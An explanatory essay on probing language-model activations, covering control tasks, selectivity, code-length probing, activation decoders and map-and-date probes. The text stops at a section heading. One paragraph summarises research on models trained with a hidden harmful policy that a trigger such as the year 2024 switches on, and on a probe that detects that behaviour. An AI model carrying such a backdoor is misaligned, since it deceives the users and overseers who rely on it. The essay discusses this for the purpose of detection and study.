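# Using known facts to check whether a model's internal directions match human concepts

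## What it means to match a concept to a direction, and what facts can test

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its designers choose how to train it, but the arithmetic itself is learned, and nobody writes down what the intermediate numbers mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out these meanings, and they often report that a certain direction inside the network stands for a certain human concept, such as a part of speech, the latitude of a city, or whether a sentence is true.

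Researchers usually test whether a direction matches a concept by using known facts, meaning labelled items whose right answers people have established without consulting the network. For example, an atlas gives the latitude of Lima, and a grammarian has marked "dog" as a noun. When readings from the network agree with thousands of such facts, how strongly the agreement supports a match depends on what the facts could have ruled out.

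### Activations, directions and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations (also called the "hidden state" or "internal representation"). In a large language model, the list has thousands of numbers for every word or piece of a word, but two are enough to show the method.

Suppose a layer computes (4, 2) for "dog", (1, −1) for "idea", (3, 4) for "sing" and (0, 1) for "walk". Neither number separates the nouns from the verbs by itself. The first is 4 and 1 for the nouns, 3 and 0 for the verbs, so no cut-off works, and the second is no better. Now take a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space, say (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying an activation by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results projects the activation onto the direction and gives one score:

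score("dog") = 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0

The same sum gives 1.4 for "idea", 0 for "sing" and −0.6 for "walk". If we count every word that scores above 0.7 as a noun, we classify all four words correctly.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. The direction and threshold above make up a linear probe, whose general form is w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the direction, and b is an offset that replaces the threshold. For a numerical property such as latitude, the probe's output is the predicted number, so there is no threshold. Probes with hidden layers can detect patterns that no single direction captures. The claim that (0.8, −0.6) stands for "noun" is a mapping, which the four scores alone do not establish.

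*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used probes to compare a network's layers and found that the classes grew steadily easier to separate with depth.

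### Decoding, representing and using a property

A probe directly tests only whether a property can be decoded from a network's activations. When the probe succeeds, people also conclude that the network represents the property and that the network uses it.

A successful linear probe shows that a layer holds a property in a format that one weighted sum of its activations can read. The layer computes those activations from the input and cannot add information about it, so a powerful enough decoder could do at least as well on the raw text. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but a linear decoder can read it only after further processing. Neuroscientists treat linear decodability as a sign that the next stage of a system could use the information. A failed probe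 proves little, because the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

If a network's activations represent a property, they stand for it and can therefore misrepresent it. Suppose the layer in the example computes (2, 0) for "soon". The score is 1.6, well above the threshold, though "soon" is an adverb. The network may have misrepresented an adverb as a noun, or the direction may stand for "not a verb" rather than "noun", in which case the score is correct. The correlations are the same under both interpretations. Baker and colleagues imagine a similar case in the brain, an area that responds identically to faces and to objects that look like faces. Judged by information alone, its activity represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. We can call a response an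 error only after specifying what the area is for.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) defines representation by three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to one task at a time makes the resulting claims less general.

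Use concerns what happens after the layer in question. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, ties information to what lies upstream of a state and use to what lies downstream. Activations can carry information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Evidence of use therefore has to come from methods other than probing, chiefly interventions, in which researchers change activations directly and observe the output, as they did in the Othello case.

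Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same distinctions to refusal, in which a language model turns down certain requests. If activations at some layer predict which requests the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. In their view, this is not enough to say that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it. That seems right, although two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the word "represents" applies. Baker and colleagues find all three notions in use across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, and decline to choose between them.

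### How researchers check a probe

The researcher first chooses a property, since a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. She collects labelled items, runs each one through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The network stays fixed from then on. She splits the items into training and test sets that don't overlap. An optimiser adjusts the probe's direction and offset to bring its predictions as close as possible to the training labels. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share of test items it then classifies correctly.

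The split between training and test items matters because activations have so many dimensions. When there are more dimensions than training items, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training items is nearly meaningless. Harding therefore calls a probe successful only if its average error on a separate test set falls below some threshold.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off chosen. AUROC avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. The example has two nouns (2.0 and 1.4) and three other words (1.6, 0 and −0.6), which make six pairs of a noun and another word. The noun scores higher in all of them except one, where "soon" scores above "idea", so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value of 0 means the direction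 separates the two groups completely but in reverse, with every positive item scoring below every negative one.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov takes an accuracy of 87.8 as an illustration and asks whether it is high or low. If 85% of the test items share one label, a rule that always guesses that label gets 85. Other comparisons from below include a probe on simple word embeddings and a probe on a copy of the network with randomised weights, which often does surprisingly well. From above, researchers can compare the probe with human performance or with a model trained specifically for the property. (Control tasks, which the part-of-speech case explains, check how much the probe could have learned by rote.)

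Careful researchers then test the probe, without retraining it, on a second dataset from another source. Success there suggests that the probe did not depend on a quirk of the first dataset. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the procedure with different random seeds and data splits, and reporting results for every layer instead of only the best one. When Belinkov reviewed the field, researchers had done little careful study of how the dataset's size and make-up affect the result.

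### What two thousand facts can rule out

There is a good reason why agreement with many facts looks convincing. Imagine a million wrong mappings, each of which errs on 1% of the facts a researcher might test, and suppose the facts are independent of one another. A given wrong mapping gets the first fact right with probability 0.99, the first two with probability 0.99², and 2,000 in a row with probability 0.99^2000, which is about two in a billion. The expected number of wrong mappings still standing is therefore

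1,000,000 × 0.99^2000 ≈ 0.002

So if a mapping agrees with all 2,000 facts, it is very unlikely to be one of the million candidates. The number of facts needed grows slowly as candidates are added. With a million candidates, it takes about 1,375 facts to reduce the expected number that agree with every fact to one, and with a trillion it takes about 2,750, only twice as many.

The result depends heavily on the error rate, as the expected number of survivors out of a million shows:

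| Facts tested | Wrong on 1% of test facts | Wrong on 0.1% of test facts | Wrong only on kinds of case never collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366,000 | 905,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 368,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 135,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 45 | 1,000,000 |

Real tests are weaker than this in two ways. First, facts from one collection are seldom independent. If the 2,000 facts fall into 20 groups of 100 near-identical sentences, and a mapping is right or wrong about a whole group at once, they test it no better than 20 independent facts would, and about 818,000 of the million mappings pass. Second, the calculation rejects a mapping at its first error, but real probes rarely score 100%, so researchers accept a high score instead. A mapping that is wrong on 1% of the facts easily passes a 95% threshold.

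More data, or more varied data, can repair both weaknesses, but not the problem in the last column. The 1% in the calculation is an error rate over the pool from which the researcher draws her facts, and a mapping can be badly wrong about the world while making no errors in that pool. Such a mapping will pass each new test with probability 1, so testing more facts from the pool can't rule it out.

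On a list of nouns and verbs, the concepts "noun" and "not a verb" apply to exactly the same words. Adding two thousand more nouns and verbs would not distinguish them, but a single adverb would, as in the earlier example of "soon". Held-out accuracy doesn't help because the held-out words come from the same list, and a second dataset helps only if it contains adverbs.

### When the evidence fits more than one answer

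Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or several other combinations. Checking the total again would not narrow the options, but learning that the shopper bought seven pieces of fruit would leave only three oranges and four apples. In science, the options can be infinite. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The calculation was easier because it had only a million candidates. John Stuart Mill suspected that the real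 list includes explanations human minds are not equipped to think of. That possibility is a problem when studying a network, which may sort the world in ways people do not.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, studied language models with a hidden harmful policy that is switched on by a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. They asked "Are you doing something dangerous?" and computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". Scores along this direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They attributed this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. The result may be good enough for an alarm, which only needs the behaviour to be decodable. But it is weak evidence that this particular direction stands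 for "dangerous", because other directions would have scored about as well.

Researchers can still find grounds for choosing between rivals. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories which fit the same observations now may make different predictions once scientists have new instruments or different background assumptions, and that one of them may already have better support from neighbouring theories. Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart immediately with a magnet. On this view, it is useful to ask which rivals to a mapping the tests so far could not have distinguished from it, and what sort of test would.

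Each of the next eight cases tries a different way of closing the gap. The first checks part-of-speech probes with control tasks, and the second compares probes for maps and dates with a floor, the score that simple inputs reach without the network's activations. The third compares equally accurate probes on restaurant reviews. The next two concern truth: one uses a wider range of sentences, and the other uses logical consistency instead of labels. The sixth uses the Othello board, where the facts are complete and interventions are possible, and the seventh examines whether a wrong mapping can pass interventions too. The last, a thought experiment about a vault, uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to raise the possibility that no set of facts, however large, singles out one mapping.

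## Part-of-speech probes: when the probe learns the facts itself

Researchers test a probe on held-out items so that it can't succeed by memorising its training examples, but this works only if the words themselves are new, and in English text most are not. Suppose the training sentences contain "the" ten thousand times, always with the label "determiner". The probe can then label "the" correctly in any new sentence as long as the activations identify the word, because it has learned from the training labels that "the" is a determiner.

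In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure how accurate a probe can become by learning the facts itself. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes an activation for each word based on the sentence around it. ELMo was trained to predict words in running text, without grammatical labels. An accurate part-of-speech probe could therefore mean that ELMo had picked up some grammar by itself, or that the probe had learned the parts of speech from its own training labels.

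### Building a control task

The known facts came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Linguists distinguish word types, the entries in the vocabulary, from word tokens, the individual occurrences. "The dog chased the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice.

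To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word type and gave it to every token of that type. If "dog" is assigned the past-tense verb tag, for example, it keeps that tag throughout the training and test sets, regardless of its role in the sentence. They drew the tags in the proportions found in the real corpus, so that guessing would be about equally accurate on both tasks.

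Knowing English is no help with these labels. "Dog" and "cat" behave alike in sentences, but their random tags have nothing to do with each other. The only way to do well is to work out which word an activation belongs to and look up the tag for that word. The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose type also appears in the training set, plus whatever guessing earns on the rest. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

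selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

When selectivity is close to zero, a high score on the real tags is weak evidence about the network, because the same probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags.

### What the ELMo probes had learned

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences, about 950,000 words. The linear probe had one direction per tag and chose the tag with the highest score. The other probes passed the activation through one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units first. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

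| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but the two are more than 20 points apart on the random tags. A researcher who looked only at the real-tag results would have had no reason to distrust the larger probe and might even have preferred it.

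Dropout was the most popular way to constrain probes. It switches off a random share of the numbers at each training step (40% in the table), so that a model can't depend on a few of them. It made the linear probe a little more selective but the one with a hidden layer slightly less so. This is probably because dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, in which a model does well on its training items and badly on new ones. Memorizing a list of words and tags doesn't cause that problem, because the list works just as well on new sentences that contain the same words. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did make the probe more selective, and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also made it more selective, since it takes fewer examples to learn how nouns behave than to learn thousands of arbitrary pairings.

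Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, scoring 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the word's identity to predict its tag. If so, the first layer's slightly higher score has little to do with grammar.

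Selectivity rose in the second layer only because word identity became harder to read there. Accuracy on the random tags fell by 6.0 points between the layers (from 71.2 to 65.2), and accuracy on the real tags fell too, so the rise in selectivity isn't evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

### How much a linear probe can memorise

A probe as simple as a set of directions can get 71.2% of random tags right because it works in so many dimensions. In 1965, the mathematician Thomas Cover published an exact count of the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two groups, and that count grows with the number of dimensions.

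In two dimensions, take three points that are not on one line and label each "yes" or "no". There are eight ways to do this, and for each of them some straight line puts the yeses on one side and the noes on the other. With four points there are 16 labellings, and a line can manage 14 of them. (If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are those that label opposite corners alike.) In d dimensions, a linear rule with an offset can fit every possible labelling of d + 1 points, as long as the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. For a larger number of points N, the number of labellings it can fit is

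2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With d = 2 and N = 4 this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The share of all 2^N labellings falls to exactly one half when N = 2(d + 1).

Many language models with around eight billion parameters have 4,096 numbers in each activation. For a layer of that size, the formula gives:

| Labelled items | Share of all yes-or-no labellings that a linear probe can fit |
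|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | about 0.05% |
| 9,000 | about 1 in 10^17 |

A linear probe on such a model would fit 2,000 coin tosses as perfectly as 2,000 facts, so a perfect fit to the facts would not show that the model encodes them. A perfect fit to 9,000 facts would be stronger evidence, because the probe would be unlikely to fit that many coin tosses perfectly.

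Cover's result is about fitting the training labels, and a probe that had only done that would normally do badly on held-out items. With the random tags it can still do well, because most of the test words also appear in the training data. ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, far too few to fit arbitrary labels on 950,000 unrelated points. But all tokens of a word share one random tag and tend to have similar activations, so the probe has far fewer things to learn, and the thousand or so most common words make up most of ordinary English text. The comparison with Cover's result is loose, since there are 45 tags instead of two and a word's activations vary with context, but it makes the 71.2% accuracy less surprising.

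### Is it a fault to memorise words?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

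H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction error, also in bits, can overstate the remaining uncertainty but never understate it. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complicated it is, and weakening it to make it more selective discards information.

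This is correct as a point about information, but it also implies that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the network, as Pimentel and colleagues accept. Layers add no information, so the activations for a sentence hold exactly as much about its grammar as the sentence does, assuming, as they do, that no two sentences produce the same activations. They suggest that researchers really want to know how easy the information is to extract, and they knew of hardly any attempt to define that. Limiting the size of a probe seems to be a crude way to measure it.

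They also object to the control task itself. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. With all ambiguity removed, the task doesn't resemble language, and a look-up table solves it as well as anything could. They add that researchers who choose probes for their selectivity will favour ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. I think this last objection counts against choosing probes for selectivity, but much less against treating low selectivity as a warning. A probe that gets 92.8% on random tags could have got most of its 97.3% on real tags by memorising.

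Their alternative, the control function, leaves the labels alone and degrades the activations. It replaces each activation with something that depends only on the word type, such as a word embedding made with a method called fastText. The gain is the extra uncertainty that the real activations remove:

gain = H(T | word alone) − H(T | activations)

For English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText embeddings left 0.39 bits, and the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, left 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Of the 11 languages tested, only five showed a gain at all. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, which is impossible in theory, because BERT's activations include the word's identity, and must come from imperfect probes. Words are simply not very ambiguous in their part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is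 not a very informative test, and it is hard to disagree. (The next case, on maps and dates, meets the same difficulty with city names.)

### Do the two controls agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question with the same mathematics. They write the probe's average error as

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + shortfall

where the shortfall is the distance between the probe's predictions and the best ones possible from those activations. The error can be low because the activations are rich in information or because the probe is good at exploiting them, which is the distinction that Hewitt and Liang drew. Zhu and Rudzicz then show that selectivity, if measured in bits instead of accuracy, and the gain from a control function go wrong in almost the same way. Each is off by the difference between the shortfalls on the real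 task and on the control, apart from a constant.

Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that selectivity and gain are about equally accurate and report that they "highly agree" in practice, but the evidence for agreement is thin. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as high because they got similar correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18, when they kept one type of control and only swapped accuracy for error in bits. But such weak agreement between two versions of the same criterion more naturally suggests that the criteria are noisy.

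The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This is not true in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each label belongs to a word and the activations reveal the word. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed how much this matters by probing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, then resetting its weights to random values and training the probes again. They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that leads GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

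| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Random tags after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

Resetting GPT-2 lowered accuracy on random tags for all three methods, and drastically for prompting, so this accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise. Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe). Judged by accuracy on the reset network, however, it learns the least by itself. It scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%.

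So selectivity depends on the probe, on how easy it is to read the part of speech from the activations, and on how easy it is to read the word from them. This fits the ELMo result, where selectivity rose from one layer to the next even though the part of speech had become no easier to read.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

A probe that learns a simple rule and a probe that memorises a long list can reach the same accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring the effort needed to reach that accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. In its set-up, Alice has the activations and the correct tags, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. That is about 0.01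 bits when p is 0.99, one bit when p is 0.5, and about 5.5 bits when the probe gives all 45 tags an equal chance.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it, which can be counted in two ways. With a variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights too, each only as precisely as necessary, so a probe that needs many exact weights takes many bits. With an online code, she never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed, and both of them train the same probe on those. She uses that probe to send the tags up to 0.2% of the data, they retrain, and so on, roughly doubling the data each time. The total is low if the probe learns from few examples. Random tags take many bits under both codes. With the variational code, the probe needs many weights to store the arbitrary pairings, and with the online code, it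 can't predict a word's random tag before the word has appeared.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe of two hidden layers, the kind that had looked least selective. Layer 0 is ELMo's representation of a word before it takes the sentence into account, and the code lengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
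|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Without a probe, sending the tags would take about 5.1 million bits. At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. At layer 0, the real tags still take fewer bits, even though accuracy is higher on the random ones. The online code gave similar results, with 96 thousand bits for the real tags and 515 thousand for the random ones at layer 1. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy did not, so there was no need to search for a suitably small probe.

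On the real tags, code length ranks layer 1 ahead of layer 2, while selectivity ranks layer 2 first. This supports the suspicion that layer 2 had higher selectivity because the random tags were harder to learn from it. The method is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes when detailing its own probes. Code length comes closer than selectivity to the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues asked for, though it still depends on which family of probes Alice and Bob agree to use.

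### Selectivity below zero and above the score itself

Hewitt and Liang had already found a case of negative selectivity. They also trained probes to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "chased". In the control version, each word type had one fixed answer, which was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

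In November 2026, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found this on a larger scale in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They used linear probes to follow 12 properties through 19 stages of training in two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For two of the properties, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at every stage in both models. Wang and colleagues explain that the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can read easily, whereas distance and depth depend on the rest of the sentence. The probes were still picking something up, since selectivity rose steadily during training even though it stayed below zero. A negative value here means that the property is harder to read than the word, and does not show that the property is absent.

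Their results also include the opposite distortion, where selectivity was too high. Five of the properties were statistics about how often words or short sequences of words occur, and for these they kept any sequence from appearing in both the training and test sets, so memorising didn't help. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, which gave them negative scores. Subtracting a negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score, and for some properties it exceeded 1, which is a perfect score. Whether selectivity is too low or too high depends largely on whether the test items repeat the training items.

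That dependence also limits where researchers can use control tasks. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six languages and probed seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo, which is poorly represented in the models' training data. But they could not build a control task for the topics of news articles, because giving each word a random label doesn't determine the label for a whole text. Names that span several words caused a similar problem. In both cases they used comparisons with untrained networks instead. The same difficulty arises for probes that classify whole sentences as true or false.

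### Selective but wrong

Control tasks test for one type of wrong mapping, in which the supposed "noun" direction is really part of a list of words. They don't help with a direction that tracks something else about the sentence. For example, a direction might give a high score to any word straight after an article or an adjective. In newspaper text, it would find many of the nouns. It would also have high selectivity, because it responds to a word's position rather than to which word it is, which makes it nearly useless for storing random tags. But it would not stand for "noun", because it would miss "dogs" in "dogs bark" and give a high score to "very" in "the very old man".

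The mistakes real probes make are a better guide than their selectivity. In "rental equipment", the Treebank marks "rental" as an adjective. The linear probe tended to call such words nouns, while the probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns. But the larger probe often marked "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, where the Treebank has a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it was combining separate cues for plural endings and names into a category that ELMo did not have. Pimentel and colleagues instead consider the more accurate probe the safer guide, because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Both interpretations fit the errors, and selectivity doesn't help to decide between them. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the directions a probe finds may contain correlates of the label, which are the subject of the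 restaurant review case.

### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe starts with no stored facts, so anything it memorises must come from its training labels. A newer approach uses a decoder that is itself a language model, already trained on much of the internet. Researchers feed it activations from the model they are studying (the target), ask a question in plain English, and get an answer in plain English. This is far more flexible than training one probe per property, but it makes it far harder to tell what the answer is based on.

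In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two activation verbalization methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the decoder's processing and needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning uses the activations of all tokens and trains the decoder to answer questions about them. Earlier work had evaluated both on questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays, with the country or athlete named in the target model's input.

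As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and decoder, the average score was 0.64 for the trained decoder, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the scores were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The trained decoder did better on some questions, such as the athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76 for Llama), but on average it did no better than the text alone. These questions therefore can't show whether a decoder is reading the target's knowledge.

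A decoder could succeed by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the questions to a language model that saw only the reconstruction. This model scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for the trained decoder, and came close to the decoder's score on most of the other questions. So the decoders could work this way, though this doesn't prove that they do.

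Li and colleagues then invented people so that they could train the target on facts the decoder had not learned. They used biographies giving each person's country, favourite food and so on. When the details were the kind one might guess from the name, the trained decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoders' answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When both the names and the details were made up, both methods scored zero on every question.

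The shuffled biographies are the most informative test, because they show the decoder's expectations overriding what the target had learned. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have held these facts in a form that any simple decoder could read. In a follow-up with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers to each question, an ordinary linear probe scored only 0.18 to 0.38 on people it had not seen. Both models were also fairly small.

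Newer decoders are meant to address this weakness. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models on a much larger and more varied set of questions about activations, including some that ask for the text before or after a given passage. Some of their tests use target models that have had extra training, and ask about information that the activations encode but the input does not state. These questions are a much better test than asking for a country's currency, because a decoder can't answer them by reconstructing the input unless it can guess the answer from what it already knows.

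*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason these decoders are hard to evaluate, since a decoder that only rebuilds the text can match one that reads the activations. The paper's proposed improvements include better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the opposite error and distinguishes what the activations contain from what the decoder can put into words. An oracle can be unable to report one particular concept, so its failure to mention that concept is weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

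## Maps and dates: when the facts are already in the words

Part-of-speech probes could do well by memorising words because the same words reappeared in the test sentences. In a list of places, most names appear only once, so a probe can't memorise the answers. But a name the probe hasn't seen can still contain clues to the location. Someone who has never heard of Dallas County, Iowa, can place it to within a few hundred kilometres by recognising "Iowa", and most people would guess that a town called Villanueva is in the Spanish-speaking world. So when a probe recovers a map from a language model, it matters how much of the map could be worked out from the names alone.

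### A map from Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of Meta language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected three sets of places with coordinates and three sets of people, works and headlines with dates. The world places came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and each had at least 5,000 page views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date.

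They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and a probe predicts 14, 28 and 44. The squared errors are 16, 4 and 36, which add up to 56. Guessing the mean of 30 every time would give 400, 0 and 400, or 800 in total. R² is therefore 1 − 56/800 = 0.93. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. These were the scores on held-out names:

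| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better than linear ones (0.926 for world places with the largest model), so a single direction per coordinate is enough to recover the information. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference. New York City had the lowest scores but also the largest relative gain from a bigger model. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities.

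### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe can give "in France" a weight of 47 and "in Japan" a weight of 36. It then predicts 47 degrees for every French city, which is close enough to the true latitudes of Paris (48.9) and Marseille (43.3) to allow a high R² overall. The model represents only which country each city is in, and the probe has learned where the countries are from its training labels.

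To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data and used the probe to predict where its cities are. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of all places whose predicted positions fall closer to a city's true location than the city's own predicted position does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance.

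The probe tended to place countries left out of its training in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has map-like features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They accepted that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same pattern. For example, if the activations also contain a feature for "in South America", a probe trained without Bolivia would still put Bolivian cities near Peru.

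Their conclusion was stronger than this caution suggests. They had asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world, and they found evidence of coherent representations. They wrote that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a model of whatever produced the text. They only conjectured that the models build a fuller causal model from these ingredients. But they did not report how well superficial statistics would predict where the same places are.

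### The same places without the network

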